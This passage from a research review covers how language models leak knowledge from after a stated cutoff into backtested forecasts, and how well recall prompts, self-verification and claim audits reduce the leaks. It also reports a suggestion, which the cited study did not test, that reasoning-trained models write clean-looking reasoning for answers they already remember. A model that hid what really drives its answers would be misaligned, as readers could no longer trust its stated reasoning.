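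GPT-4o's strict score was 50.5% with P1, 64.6% with Self-Recall, and 66.4% with both prompts together. With P1, 6.2% of its answers passed under lenient scoring but failed under strict scoring, so most of its errors were present-day answers.

The strict score probably overstates the model's ability. According to the question-generation instructions in *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?*, each question should have four options, two of them clearly wrong whether or not the later event happened. A model that rejects the actual outcome can often find the expected answer by elimination. A forecaster in a backtest usually has no list of options and would have to work out the alternative unaided.

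Self-Recall accounts for about 14 of the 16 points GPT-4o gained. Adding Question-Recall gained the other two, or roughly 9 to 12 questions, which is too few to show that the combination is better than Self-Recall alone. Self-Recall's large effect is surprising because its sentence only repeats a date already in the prompt and contains nothing about the question.

Even with both prompts, a third of GPT-4o's counterfactual answers fail the strict test. Not all of these failures are leaks, because some answers are wrong for other reasons and some of the expected answers are doubtful, as with Morocco and the Africa Cup of Nations. A failure rate that high would still be a serious problem in a backtest.

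The printed example for word meanings shows how recall can fail. The model has to define "flash mob" as if its knowledge ended in 2002, and the expected answer is that the term has no clear definition. With Self-Recall, the model wrote that its knowledge was limited to information from before 2003, then gave the modern definition, which mentions social media. With Question-Recall, it wrote that the first widely recognized flash mob took place in 2003. That date is after the cutoff, but the model still gave the same definition.

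A correct answer can also follow a questionable recall. Question-Recall with a 2020 cutoff produced the expected "no" to the question about Bitcoin in El Salvador. But its overview added that "plans were discussed" in 2020, although President Nayib Bukele announced the plan in June 2021. The scoring covers only the final answer, so this counts as a full success. In a probability forecast, the same remark could raise the estimate.

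### The same event with ten different cutoffs

The three older sets pair each question with a single cutoff, so they can't show how the cutoff gap affects the result. Asai and colleagues therefore built the Multi-cutoff Historical Event Benchmark, the set of 900 events on which chain-of-thought also helped Llama 3.3 70B. They took wars, battles and other events from Wikidata, a public database of structured facts, and asked the model under test what year each event happened, without stating a cutoff. After dropping the events the model misdated, they sampled 100 from each century from the 13th to the 21st.

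Every question has the form "Has a historical event called X ever occurred?" Each event has ten cutoffs, starting at the end of the year before the event and moving back one year at a time, for a total of 9,000 questions.

Llama 3.3 70B answered 72.0% of the questions correctly with P1 and 89.5% with both recall prompts, the best result of any prompt tested. P1 worked better when the cutoff was further before the event, much as Liu and colleagues found for event dates. Even at 89.5%, the model still answered about 950 times that an event had occurred when the event came after the stated cutoff.

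However, since the right answer is always "no", a model that had become too cautious to confirm any event would score 100%. Question-Recall could easily push a model toward such caution, because it provides a sentence to use when nothing notable happened before the cutoff, and a model that copies this sentence has almost answered "no" already.

Asai and colleagues could have used the same events to check whether recall simply makes models say "no" more often. Under their rules, the answer becomes "yes" once the cutoff is later than the event, but they didn't test such cutoffs. Recall also improved results on the factual set, where the expected answers are mixed. For example, a model whose memory ends in 2019 should say that TikTok is accessible in India, which banned the app in 2020. A general drift toward "no" therefore can't easily explain all the gains, but it could still explain much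 of Llama's gain on the historical events.

The questions also differ greatly from forecasting questions. Many of the cutoffs fall centuries before most of the model's training text was written. The wording also reveals that the event happened, by calling it "historical" and often using a name invented afterward. For example, nobody in 1336 could have been asked about the Hundred Years' War, which began the following year. A backtest question requires a probability, so "no" is not an adequate answer.

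### What recall may cost on permitted questions

Two studies of role-play suggest that this caution has a drawback. Ahn and colleagues tested GPT-4o and the older GPT-4 Turbo on questions about a character's future and past. When their method first placed the event in the story, GPT-4o's success on questions about the character's future rose from 46.0% to 94.5%, but its success on past events that the character had witnessed fell from 90% to 83%. They attribute the drop to occasional mistakes in the placing step, which can label a past event as future. The drop amounts to seven questions out of 100 and could be chance, and GPT-4 Turbo showed none. However, GPT-3.5 and a small Mistral model also lost five or six points.

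A model can state the limit of its knowledge and then answer past it. In *Concept Incongruence*, Bai, Peng and colleagues (2025) had models play 100 historical figures and asked who was US president in years before and after each figure's death. They expected the models to decline questions about the years after. With an ordinary role-play prompt, Llama 3.1 8B declined only 18.7% of these questions, and in 60% of those cases it gave an answer anyway. Playing Marie Curie, it said it didn't know the 46th president, offered to ask her husband, and reported that he had named Joe Biden.

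A stricter prompt supplied the year of death and told the model to compare it with the year in the question. The share of later questions declined rose by 75.5 percentage points for Llama and 66.1 for Gemma 2 9B. But the accuracy of the answers they did give fell by 6.5 points for Llama and 8.1 for Gemma. These are small models from 2024, and unlike in Self-Recall, the researchers supplied the date and the rule. Even so, a backtest needs accurate knowledge from before the cutoff as much as it needs to exclude later knowledge, and a benchmark on which every correct answer is "no" cannot detect this loss of accuracy.

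### Why recall might help

Asai and colleagues don't directly test why their prompts work. They cite *Better Zero-Shot Reasoning with Role-Play Prompting* (2023) as an inspiration for Self-Recall. In that study, the researchers told a 2023 version of ChatGPT that it was, for example, an excellent math teacher. They had the model acknowledge the role several times, then placed the best acknowledgement before every question. On a task of joining the last letters of several words, accuracy rose from 23.8% to 84.2%. The paper's explanation is that the role leads the model to reason step by step.

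That explanation doesn't fit Self-Recall, because its format allows only one sentence about the cutoff before the answer. This leaves no room for step-by-step reasoning, which also made GPT-4o much worse on the counterfactual questions.

Question-Recall is easier to explain, since it could help the model compare the event's date with the cutoff. Bai and colleagues found that the models' internal representation of a character's death year was vague, which would explain why refusals increased gradually around that year instead of jumping. A stated cutoff removes this difficulty because the prompt contains the date. Question-Recall asks the model for the event's date, while Self-Recall asks only for the cutoff, which the model already has.

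Self-Recall may instead work because the model keeps its answer consistent with the cutoff it has just stated. After "my knowledge ends in 2004", the answer "never launched" is a more natural continuation than "2007". Two controls could test this. One would replace the sentence with filler of the same length, since Gekhman and colleagues found that filler alone can change how well a model recalls facts. In the other, the researcher would write the sentence and insert it before the answer. If that worked equally well, the model would not need to recall the cutoff itself.

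### The nearest thing to a replication

No published study seems to have repeated the experiment with Self-Recall or Question-Recall. The closest is a side test in *CHARM* (Han, Park and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark in which models play 40 real and fictional characters. The test concerns the limits of a character's world, not a stated cutoff. For example, a model playing Shakespeare is asked who taught Beth Harmon, the heroine of *The Queen's Gambit*, to play chess, and the right answer among five options is "I cannot answer that question".

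GPT-4o declined 10.4% of 732 such questions when it received them on their own, and 80.6% when it first had to say, in the same conversation, whether its character knew the person in question. Han and colleagues see this as a promising remedy, but they can't tell whether the model was applying the character's limits or just staying consistent with its earlier "no".

In about 570 cases, GPT-4o denied knowing the person in one run and answered the question in another, but it picked the correct answer in only 60 of them. Most of the answers that turned into refusals must therefore have been wrong, not leaks. The test shows that an earlier statement can make GPT-4o decline far more often, but it is much weaker evidence that the statement stops the model from using what it knows.

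GPT-5.5 may need this step less than GPT-4o on some questions and more on others. On questions that ask historical characters about modern things, such as what Shakespeare does when his smartphone battery dies, GPT-5.5 denied the knowledge and then answered anyway 4.5% of the time, compared with 65.0% for GPT-4o. On questions about specific people and characters, it did so 87.8% of the time, compared with 78.0% for GPT-4o, and its answers were mostly true. Han and colleagues ran the two-step test only on GPT-4o, so their results don't show whether it would help where GPT-5.5 fails.

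*BioStudyBench* (2026), published four months after the recall prompts, still avoids stated cutoffs. It tests models on biomedical studies that first appeared after June 2026, the latest training cutoff among the models it covers. Its stated reasons are that models told to ignore later knowledge still use it when it is causally relevant, and that instructions don't stop them from recalling memorized values. Asai and colleagues report their largest gains on questions where later knowledge is causally relevant, but they did not test recall prompts on memorized figures such as share prices.

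## Asking the model to check an answer for leaks

A recall prompt tries to prevent a leak before the model answers. Self-verification lets the model answer first and then asks it to look for leaks in what it wrote. Liu and colleagues took the idea from earlier research in which models reviewed their own answers to remove made-up facts. On most ExAnte tasks the procedure has three steps:

1. The model writes a draft in reply to the zero-shot prompt.
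2. A follow-up message asks whether the draft relied on information from after the stated cutoff.
3. If the model thinks it did, it writes a new answer. Otherwise the draft stands.

In the stock version, the model is told that the prediction is hypothetical and that any number it finds reasonable is acceptable. In the Wikipedia version, the draft prompt already includes a cutoff instruction, and the model then judges each fact separately, in the role of a knowledgeable person living just before the cutoff year. If it decides that such a person wouldn't have known a fact, it has to write new facts. A list of five facts therefore needs five checks, and even the simplest version of self-verification doubles the number of replies.

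### Results on the four ExAnte tasks

The table gives the leakage rates (in %) with the zero-shot prompt and then after self-verification.

| Task | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Gemini 1.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stock price a year ahead | 86.6 → 5.4 | 86.6 → 26.0 | 36.2 → 6.6 |
| Event date, cutoff a week before | 67.3 → 34.1 | 60.3 → 2.7 | 97.4 → 20.0 |
| Event date, cutoff a month before | 34.0 → 22.3 | 34.8 → 4.2 | 96.6 → 7.1 |
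| Event date, cutoff a year before | 12.1 → 4.2 | 27.9 → 4.2 | 86.1 → 3.8 |
| Five facts about a Wikipedia topic | 12.5 → 12.5 | 19.8 → 23.2 | 13.8 → 14.8 |
| List of computer science papers | 82.0 → 80.9 | 66.2 → 40.3 | 78.4 → 38.5 |

Self-verification has the best overall record of the five prompts in ExAnte, though Liu and colleagues overstate it a little. They report that it was the best prompt for event dates in seven of the nine combinations of model and cutoff gap, but in their table it was best in six. The cutoff instruction did better for GPT-4o at gaps of a month and a year, and for Claude at a year. Liu and colleagues also report that self-verification leaked least on stock prices for all three models, but this is true only of Claude. GPT-4o leaked slightly less with the chain-of-thought prompt, and Gemini with the cutoff instruction. These rates were so low that luck could account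 for most of the remaining "leaks".

A researcher could also combine the two methods by forbidding later knowledge in the draft prompt and then checking the draft. ExAnte tests that combination only on Wikipedia facts, where no prompt made much difference.

### Where checking is easy

Questions about when an event happened suit this kind of check because the answer is itself a date. If the draft gives January 13, 2012 and the follow-up message names January 11 as the cutoff, the model only has to compare two dates already in the conversation. It doesn't have to recall when the event happened, the step that seems to go wrong when the cutoff gap is short.

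This would explain the results for Gemini. When the cutoff was a week before the event, the cutoff instruction barely affected Gemini's leakage, but a check reduced it to 20.0%. Gemini could apply the cutoff to a date once the date was written down. Claude's leakage after a check was low at all three gaps, without the usual rise at one week.

The event-date task also makes self-verification look more effective than it is. Every event in it happened after the cutoff, so a model that admits to a leak whenever asked would do as well as one that compares the dates. A revised answer that is one day off would also pass. Liu and colleagues don't report how many revised answers were "I don't know" and how many were other dates.

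The paper lists are harder to check, because a title contains no date and the check depends on the model's stored information about when the paper appeared. Yet this is the only task where self-verification clearly worked and the other prompts didn't. The share of individual papers that were late fell from 32.7% to 10.1% for Claude and from 35.1% to 18.1% for Gemini, while the share that received a citation in their first year hardly changed. These two models evidently had more information about publication dates than their first lists suggested, and they used it when asked directly but not when given a general ban. Some of the gain may come from papers from earlier years, which the leak rule would pass even though the prompt asks only for papers from the year of the cutoff.

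A share price has no date in it either. To recognize 129.93 as a leak, a model has to recall Apple's actual share price on the day in question or treat such a precise number as suspect. GPT-4o's fall from 86.6% to 5.4% is therefore surprising. The prompt allowed any reasonable number, which may have helped, since a model that just changes its number will usually pass. The average distance from the analysts' forecasts rose from $72 to $176 for GPT-4o and from $66 to $183 for Claude, but fell from $78 to $68 for Gemini. Share splits distort this measure, so it can't show whether the new numbers were serious forecasts.

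The check may have had little to remove on Wikipedia facts, because some of the "leaks" are probably old facts that editors added late. A model that checks such a fact will correctly keep it, and the fact will still count toward the leakage rate.

Ding and colleagues also found that self-verification helped much more on event dates than on Wikipedia facts. Average leakage on event dates fell from 76.8% to 29.5% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 69.8% to 15.2% for Qwen2.5-14B. On Wikipedia facts, it went from 21.8% to 22.0% for the smaller model and from 23.3% to 20.5% for the larger one. Their study is also one of the few to test prompts with several worked examples on real events. The examples did about as well as self-verification on event dates, with leakage of 21.8% for the smaller model and 19.2% for the larger one, but they raised leakage on Wikipedia facts by about five and eight percentage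 points, respectively.

### How a check fails

Liu and colleagues describe four ways in which self-verification can go wrong. The most common in their printed figures is missing a leak. In one example with a cutoff of July 1, 2018, the model's list included the BERT paper, which first appeared on October 11 of that year, but the model's check of the list returned "No leakage."

GPT-4o often missed leaks when it checked lists of papers. In 294 trials, it answered "no leakage" 161 times, reported a leak 44 times, and produced no usable revision in the other 89. About 80% of the lists (roughly 235) contained a paper published after the cutoff. GPT-4o therefore reported a leak in fewer than one in five of those lists, and at least 100 of its 161 "no leakage" answers were wrong.

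A model may also detect a leak but fail to remove it. Given a cutoff at the end of 2011, one model wrote that Facebook had gone public in May 2012. It revised this to "Facebook's successful 2012 IPO raised $16 billion", which includes more information from after the cutoff than the draft did.

Overcorrection is the opposite mistake, in which a model rejects a valid answer and introduces a leak while rewriting it. The example Liu and colleagues print is instead another failed revision, because the draft already contained a leak. With the cutoff again at the end of 2011, the draft stated that Facebook's acquisition of Instagram "marked its expansion into photo-sharing platforms", though they note that the acquisition hadn't happened yet. The model was right to object, but its revision added the price of $1 billion and the date, April 2012. They say that overcorrection mostly affects numerical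 tasks, but they give no numerical example and no count.

Finally, the model may leave its draft unchanged even when asked to revise any leak. One draft gave Microsoft's share price on September 7, 2022 as $256.06, although the cutoff was a year earlier. The true price was $258.09, and the shares stood at about $300 on the cutoff date. Asked to check this, the model kept the leaked number, replying that it couldn't predict a future price without using later information and would therefore "maintain my previous response".

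Models often miss errors, and fail to repair ones they find, when they check other kinds of work. *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (2026) tested ten agents, language models that carry out computer tasks by typing commands. The agents checked their work in nearly every case, and 93% of the errors they flagged were real. But they missed many errors and repaired only about half of those they found. GPT-4o's results on the paper lists look similar, with few flags and many missed errors.

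Self-criticism also helped little in the role-play study by Ahn and colleagues. When GPT-4 Turbo criticized and revised its own replies, the share that stayed within what the character could know about the future rose only from 46.5% to 48.0%, a gain of three questions out of 200. Telling the model where each event fell in the story helped far more.

### A fresh copy and a hint

The model usually checks its draft in the same conversation. The draft is then part of the text the model continues, which may make the model less likely to revise it. Liu and colleagues therefore also gave the stock predictions to another copy of the same model, with no access to the earlier conversation. In both settings, they tried adding a hint to consider the actual price on the day in question, without stating that price.

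The published paper discusses this comparison but leaves out the tables, which Liu and colleagues had printed in the May 2025 version. The leakage rates (in %) were:

| Model | Same conversation | Same conversation, hint | Fresh copy | Fresh copy, hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 21.3 | 16.5 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 1.2 | 1.3 | 0.7 | 1.8 |
| GPT-4o | 1.5 | 3.4 | 19.7 | 4.1 |

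The same-conversation rates are averages of the company figures, which seem to use the narrower 1% band. That would explain why GPT-4o's 1.5% is lower than the 5.4% in the main results.

Liu and colleagues conclude that leakage is generally lower with a fresh copy. Claude's leakage fell sharply, to 0.1%, or about one answer in more than 1,100. GPT-4o's rose from 1.5% to 19.7% without the hint and from 3.4% to 4.1% with it, though the paper presents the second change as a drop. Gemini's fell without the hint and rose with it. A fresh copy therefore did better in three of the six comparisons and worse in the other three.

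Gemini's low rates with a fresh copy are also hard to trust. Liu and colleagues report that Gemini failed to produce a revision there 39% of the time without the hint and 44% with it, leaving the original leak in place. Its zero-shot leak rate on the same company figures was about 21%. If 39% of those leaks had survived, the final rate would have been around 8%, not the reported 0.7%. Liu and colleagues probably left the failed cases out of the calculation.

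The hint may explain part of GPT-4o's result. A fresh copy given only a number has no obvious reason to flag it, and GPT-4o missed far fewer leaks once the hint prompted it to recall the true price. In a real backtest, though, such a hint would do harm, because it would prompt the model to recall the outcome just before writing a new forecast. If the model then rejects its draft for being too close to the true outcome, it is using that outcome to choose the replacement.

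The check would also reject honest forecasts that happened to be right. This matters little for share prices, because few honest forecasts made a year ahead land within 3% of the actual price. But on a yes-or-no question, a sensible forecast of 80% for an event that did happen might look like a leak, and lowering it would make the model seem worse at forecasting than it is.

A fresh copy of the model that wrote the draft has the same memory, including the same gaps. *Verification Mirage* (2026) tested the effect of this on questions about medical images. Six models judged wrong answers from all six, in a fresh context, and were not told which model had written them. Each model's odds of accepting a wrong answer were between 2.3 and 8.5 times as high for its own errors as for comparable errors by other models. If a model wrongly dates a paper to June, a fresh copy will probably do the same.

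*Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026) reports that splitting the check into steps slightly raised the share of errors the model detected, from 55% to 59%. The model wrote questions that would expose errors in its solution, answered each one in a separate call without seeing the solution, and then compared the answers with the solution.

When a model checks its own answer for leaks, finding the errors may be a bigger problem than bias toward its own draft. *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision* (2026) tested whether four models resisted a correct fix more often when the draft was their own, and found little or no such effect. But software had already verified those fixes, whereas a model checking for leaks has to find the error itself, without an outside signal. The same paper cites earlier surveys that found no consensus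 that models can reliably correct themselves without one.

### Checking the claims behind a forecast

ExAnte's check covers a whole answer and, except on Wikipedia facts, uses one general question. In *All Leaks Count, Some Count More*, Zhang, Chen and Stadie (2026) tested a more elaborate version on newer models and real forecasting questions. Two of the four methods they compared work without a web search.

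**Temporal Hint** adds to a cutoff instruction by telling the model to list its evidence, give the date each fact became public, reason from the list and then make a forecast. **Self-Correction** uses that answer as a draft. In a separate call, the model acts as an auditor, checking each claim and flagging any that became public after the cutoff. The model then rewrites the answer without the flagged claims. In a last call, it makes the final forecast using only claims that passed the audit.

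The name "Self-Correction" may be inaccurate. The only model the paper names for this kind of audit is Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, so a different model may have written the draft.

To score both methods, Zhang and colleagues measure how much of the reasoning behind a forecast depends on leaked claims. Counting the claims wouldn't be enough, because a leaked claim may be irrelevant to the forecast. They therefore give each claim a weight called a Shapley value, a concept from game theory for dividing a result among the players who produced it. They rerun the forecast with different subsets of the claims and record how far the score moves each time they add a given claim. The claim's weight, φ, is its average effect over all the orders in which the claims could be added. The measure, **Shapley-DCLR**, is the leaked claims' share of the total weight:

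Shapley-DCLR = Σ |φᵢ| ℓᵢ / Σ |φᵢ|

Here ℓᵢ is 1 if claim *i* leaks and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose a forecast uses three claims with weights 0.5, 0.3 and −0.2, and only the second leaks. The measure is then 0.3 / (0.5 + 0.3 + 0.2), or 30%. The minus sign drops out because a claim can influence a forecast in either direction.

One question was whether Elon Musk would face sanctions for a tweet about buying out Tesla, with a cutoff of September 1, 2018. Qwen3.5-35B made seven claims, four of them about a settlement with the US financial regulator that came on September 29. The model dated three of these four to late August, which would have made them look acceptable. The four leaked claims carried 46.2% of the weight.

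Zhang and colleagues ran both methods on 1,942 yes-or-no questions that had resolved before every model's training cutoff. As a control, they used 827 questions that resolved after all the cutoffs, so the models' training data could not include the outcomes.

| Model | Leaked share, older questions | Average Brier score, older questions | Leaked share, control questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B | 5.2% → 1.6% | 0.195 → 0.201 | 0.6% → 0.5% |
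| Kimi K2.5 | 2.7% → 1.7% | 0.132 → 0.132 | 0.5% → 0.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 1.0% → 0.8% | 0.161 → 0.160 | 0.2% → 0.2% |

The first figure in each pair is for Temporal Hint and the second for Self-Correction. Judging by the control questions, the measure seems to raise few false alarms. Those few come from invented claims that happen to have a late date.

The check helped Qwen most and made almost no difference to Claude, which already had few visible leaks. Forecast accuracy hardly changed for any of the models. The figures don't show whether the leaked claims had contributed little to the forecasts or the models kept using the same knowledge after the claims were removed.

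Part of the fall in leakage may also come from the test itself, because the same auditing prompt is used to choose which claims to remove and later to identify leaks. Scoring adds a web search, but only for claims whose dates the auditor flags as missing or implausible. A leak with a plausible false date could therefore be missed both times.

### Stocks, salaries and court cases

Zhang and colleagues then used Qwen3.5-35B on three tasks in which later knowledge should help to different degrees. The model ranked five American shares by their returns between December 2019 and June 2020, with a cutoff of December 1, 2019. It also estimated the yearly value of basketball players' new contracts and predicted the outcomes of court cases. Each task has its own performance score, where higher is better.

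| Task | Questions | Leaked share | Performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share returns | 100 | 26.0% → 10.2% | 0.704 → 0.602 |
| Salaries | 137 | 58.5% → 11.3% | 0.635 → 0.555 |
| Court cases | 100 | 11.7% → 5.6% | 0.815 → 0.813 |

A random ranking of the shares would score 0.5 on average, so the check removed about half of the model's advantage over chance. Zhang and colleagues treat the drop as a correction rather than a drawback, which is reasonable because nobody could have foreseen the pandemic on December 1, 2019. This interpretation is less certain for salaries. The check also limits the final forecast to a short list of approved claims, which could exclude useful knowledge from before the cutoff. Running the same comparison on contracts signed after the model's training cutoff would show how much the check reduces accuracy when there is nothing to leak.

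In one of three individual cases, the model had to rank five healthcare companies, including the vaccine maker Moderna. Five of the nine claims in its first answer came from after the cutoff. The audit removed the three most obvious, including the outbreak of COVID-19, and the leaked share fell from 55.7% to 30.5%. Two vaguer claims remained, one of which was that Moderna's share price was about $100, when it was about $20 at the time. In the new ranking, the model still placed Moderna first and got only the last two companies in the wrong order.

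The audit missed the leak in the case of Kevin Durant, who agreed to join the Brooklyn Nets on June 30, 2019. With a cutoff of June 23, the model wrote that reports "in late June" had him signing for four years and $164 million. The auditor accepted the vague date, although the claim revealed the answer. After the audit, the estimate was still $41.0 million a year, against a true figure of $41.06 million, and the leaked share was still about 22%. The leak was detected when the auditing prompt was used for scoring, so the prompt's two uses don't always give the same result.

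The third case is a federal appeals court case, although the paper describes the set as Supreme Court cases. Joyce Hargress was appealing the US government's denial of her disability benefits. All five claims in the model's first answer described the court's ruling, which came two months after the cutoff, and the model gave Hargress no chance of winning. The audit flagged all five. The new claims described the standard of review and the earlier proceedings, and the forecast of her chance of winning rose to 15%. The leaked share fell from 100% to zero.

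### Memory that appears in no claim

Zhang and colleagues regard the 15% as legitimate uncertainty, and it may be, since such appeals often fail and a lawyer might have given a similar figure. But the model had just recalled that Hargress lost. The instruction in the final call to use only the approved claims was just another prompt instruction, and the model could have moved from zero to 15% because that looked like a suitable forecast for someone who didn't know the outcome. Shapley-DCLR would be zero either way, because it covers only the claims the model wrote down.

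The formula has the same limitation. The weights of all the claims add up to the difference between the score with every claim and the score with none. When Zhang and colleagues rerun a forecast without claims, the model still has its memory, and the rerun prompt states no cutoff. Suppose the model remembers that an event happened and gives it a 90% probability with no claims and 92% with all of them. The measure then covers only the two percentage points that the claims add. If none of the claims leaks, the result is 0%, although nearly the whole forecast came from memory.

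In a forecasting test by Li and colleagues, cutoff instructions reduced mentions of later events in the models' written reasoning, but the accuracy of the forecasts still suggested leakage.

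## Forecasts that use later knowledge without mentioning it

**Silent leakage** occurs when a model uses later knowledge in a forecast but mentions nothing from after the stated cutoff. Methods that count leaks in a model's stated claims, such as the one Zhang and colleagues developed, therefore miss it. In January 2026, Li and colleagues looked for it by examining the accuracy of the forecasts instead.

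The "newer" questions resolved after every model's training cutoff, so the models could not know the outcomes. Li and colleagues call this **true ignorance**. The "older" questions resolved before every training cutoff, and the researchers instructed the models to use only earlier knowledge, which they call **simulated ignorance**. If the instruction worked, the forecasts should be about equally accurate on both sets.

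### Nine models on older and newer questions

The nine models, including GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-R1, answered about 470 Metaculus questions. The instruction set the stated cutoff at January 1, 2023. Each model forecast every question three times with the instruction and three times without it, and Li and colleagues averaged each set of three forecasts.

Without the instruction, the models did much better on the older questions. The instruction closed 48% of that gap, but all nine models still did better on the older questions. The remaining gap averages about 0.07 in Brier score, which implies an original gap of about 0.14. Also asking for step-by-step reasoning made little difference.

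The instruction closed 91% of the gap on business questions but only 33% on politics and geopolitics, leaving gaps of 0.010 and 0.111. Li and colleagues suggest that heavy coverage of events such as elections makes the outcomes harder to suppress. That may be only part of the reason, because these figures imply original gaps of about 0.11 for business and 0.17 for politics and geopolitics, so the models had apparently remembered many business outcomes too. The percentages are rough, since each of the six subject areas probably had only a few dozen older questions.

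A smaller gap also doesn't prove that a model stopped using its memory, since it may only be imitating a less informed forecaster.

### Reasoning that looks clean

Li and colleagues had GPT-4o check the models' written reasoning on the older questions for anything that nobody could have known by January 1, 2023. GPT-4o found no such information in 98.8% of the responses from the three models trained to reason and 98.2% of those from the other six. Yet, as noted earlier, the models trained to reason had the larger gap (0.097 against 0.067).

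Too few responses failed the check to explain this. Leaks in 1.2% of the responses could lower the average Brier score by at most 0.012, because the score for a single forecast can improve by at most 1. GPT-4o may have missed some leaks, but human annotators agreed with it on 94% of a sample of 36 responses.

Li and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning teaches models to construct acceptable reasoning for an answer they already know, but did not test this. There is stronger evidence that someone reading the reasoning from either group would have found almost nothing to object to.

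The individual examples are less convincing. Gemini 2.5 Pro had to forecast whether Russia and Ukraine would have a lasting ceasefire by January 1, 2024. It reasoned that such ceasefires are rare within a year, suggested 10–20% as a rough starting point, and then forecast 4%. There was no ceasefire, and the model's memory of this may have lowered its forecast, but a careful forecaster who didn't know the outcome could also have said 4%.

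Li and colleagues contrast this with a question about a ceasefire between Israel and Lebanon by January 1, 2025, which they treat as a case of true ignorance. The model gave a probability of 45%. The ceasefire began in November 2024, before the model's listed training cutoff of January 2025, so the model may have known about it. In its reasoning, the model also cites a report from November 25, 2024, almost two years after the stated cutoff.

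In another example, the later knowledge appears openly in the answer. Asked whether a new country would join NATO in 2023, Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a probability of 100% and wrote that the Turkish and Hungarian parliaments had ratified the accession. Both parliaments voted on Finland's membership in March 2023, after the stated cutoff.

### Whether the newer questions were harder

Li and colleagues checked in three ways whether the models did worse on the newer questions because those questions were harder. They started with human forecasters. In the first two weeks after each question opened, Metaculus users averaged 0.232 on the older questions and 0.243 on the newer ones, so people evidently found the two sets about equally hard.

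Li and colleagues give averages of 0.11 and 0.24 for the models and label the 0.11 as simulated ignorance, but that figure almost certainly comes from runs without the instruction. The difference of 0.13 is far larger than the gaps they report with the instruction and close to the original gap of about 0.14. Their overview of the experiment also gives 0.11 as the score of models that were free to use what they knew. The right figure to compare with the human difference of 0.011 is therefore about 0.07, which is still more than six times as large.

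The human scores also don't account for how far ahead the model has to forecast. A model that followed the instruction would forecast every question from January 1, 2023. The older questions resolved within about 15 months of that date and the newer ones more than two years after it, so such a model should still do worse on the newer set. The Metaculus users answered each question as it opened, so they didn't face this difference.

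Li and colleagues avoided the problem by comparing two models on the same questions, all of which resolved in the last quarter of 2024. DeepSeek-V3.2 could have learned the outcomes in training, but GPT-5.1, with a training cutoff of September 2024, could not. DeepSeek scored 0.136 and GPT-5.1 scored 0.204, where lower is better. On questions that were new to both models, GPT-5.1 did slightly better (0.21 against 0.23), so better forecasting skill does not explain DeepSeek's lead on the 2024 questions.

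Finally, they tracked both models' scores by quarter. GPT-5.1's Brier score rose by about 0.13 at its own training cutoff, while DeepSeek's rose by about 0.17 at the start of 2025. If the newer questions were harder, both models should have got worse at the same time.

The timing is persuasive, but the size of the jumps is uncertain. If DeepSeek's score rose by 0.17 from 0.136, it reached about 0.31 in the next quarter. That is worse than always forecasting 50% would score, and much worse than the model's average on questions whose answers it could not have known. The quarter may have contained unusually hard questions, or too few to give a reliable average.

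### The advantage of recent training data

In *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (August 2026), Zhang and Stadie raised a different objection. A model can do better on events from before its training cutoff without remembering the outcomes, because it has legitimate background knowledge of the period around the cutoff, and that knowledge gets staler as later events unfold. They call this effect **recency**. A simple comparison of scores before and after the cutoff can't distinguish it from leakage.

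Zhang and Stadie demonstrated this with GPT-5, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.6 and MiniMax-M3. The questions came from ForecastBench, a public forecasting benchmark. Each had resolved at least 30 days after the model's published training cutoff, so the models should not have known any of the outcomes. Zhang and Stadie split each model's questions at the median resolution date and measured how far its Brier score beat the crowd's in each half.

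Four of the five models did significantly better on the earlier half, by 0.044 to 0.061. An auditor who mistook the dividing date for the training cutoff would have concluded that all four were leaking.

The gaps nearly vanished when all five models were compared on the same questions, which resolved between March and July 2026. Zhang and Stadie take this as a sign that longer periods produce more recency. But a change in the mix of questions over time could have the same effect.

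They also take the result as support for the published training cutoffs, but the evidence is weak. GPT-5.5's gap fell from 0.061 to 0.008 once the comparison left out January and February 2026. The same drop could also happen if the model's training data ran slightly past its published cutoff of December 1, 2025.

Even so, gaps of this size matter for Li and colleagues' results. With the instruction, they found average gaps of 0.064 to 0.097. Recency could account for a good part of what looked like leakage, though one gap can't be subtracted from the other because the two studies use different questions and scores.

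### Why more questions don't help

Zhang and Stadie also prove that an ordinary backtest can't measure leakage, however many questions it contains. They assume only that leakage doesn't make forecasts worse on average and that it stops at the training cutoff. The argument runs as follows:

1. After the training cutoff, nothing can leak, so the model's measured error is its honest error.
2. Before the training cutoff, the measured error is the honest error minus whatever the model gained from leakage. The backtest gives only the result of this subtraction.
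3. Honest performance can change over time in any way, so the honest error on later questions doesn't reveal the honest error on earlier ones.

Suppose a model's average Brier score on older questions is 0.17. Without leakage, its score might still be 0.17, or it might be 0.22, which would mean leakage improved it by 0.05. In principle it could be as high as 1, the worst possible score, which would mean an improvement of 0.83. Adding more questions would make the 0.17 more precise but wouldn't narrow this range. Even if we assume that the model without leakage would do no worse than someone who always says 50%, and so scores 0.25, leakage could have improved the score by anything from zero to 0.08.

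This also means equal scores before and after the training cutoff don't show that a backtest is free of leakage. If the older questions were harder, leakage could have raised their scores to match the newer ones.

Lopez-Lira and colleagues showed that a model's answers under a cutoff instruction can't be used to determine what it would have answered without the later training data. Zhang and Stadie later added recency to the problem and identified outside information that can solve it.

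### Two ways to measure leakage

One method is to check whether forecast error jumps at a known training cutoff. Without leakage, error should change gradually over time. A model can remember outcomes only from before the cutoff, so a sudden rise in error there measures leakage. Economists call this a regression discontinuity design.

The jump measures leakage only for events from just before the training cutoff. It may understate leakage for earlier events, because the latest events have had little time to appear in the training data. The jump is also smaller because some events that resolve just after the cutoff are effectively decided before it.

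The other method uses a control model that could not have seen any of the outcomes and whose performance changes over time as the tested model's would without leakage. Suppose the tested model's Brier score is 0.09 higher on newer questions than on older ones, and the control's is 0.05 higher. The 0.04 difference is the estimated leakage. If the tested model scored 0.15 on the older questions, its corrected score is 0.19. This is a difference-in-differences estimate, and it can be badly off if the control is a poor match. A third method, asking each question in several wordings, can detect leakage but not measure it, and it failed Zhang and Stadie's own stability check on real forecasts.

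The jumps at each model's own training cutoff come closer to answering the recency objection than Li and colleagues' other two controls do. They are a rough version of the jump method because they compare whole quarters and cover only two models. The human scores don't address recency, because people have no training cutoff.

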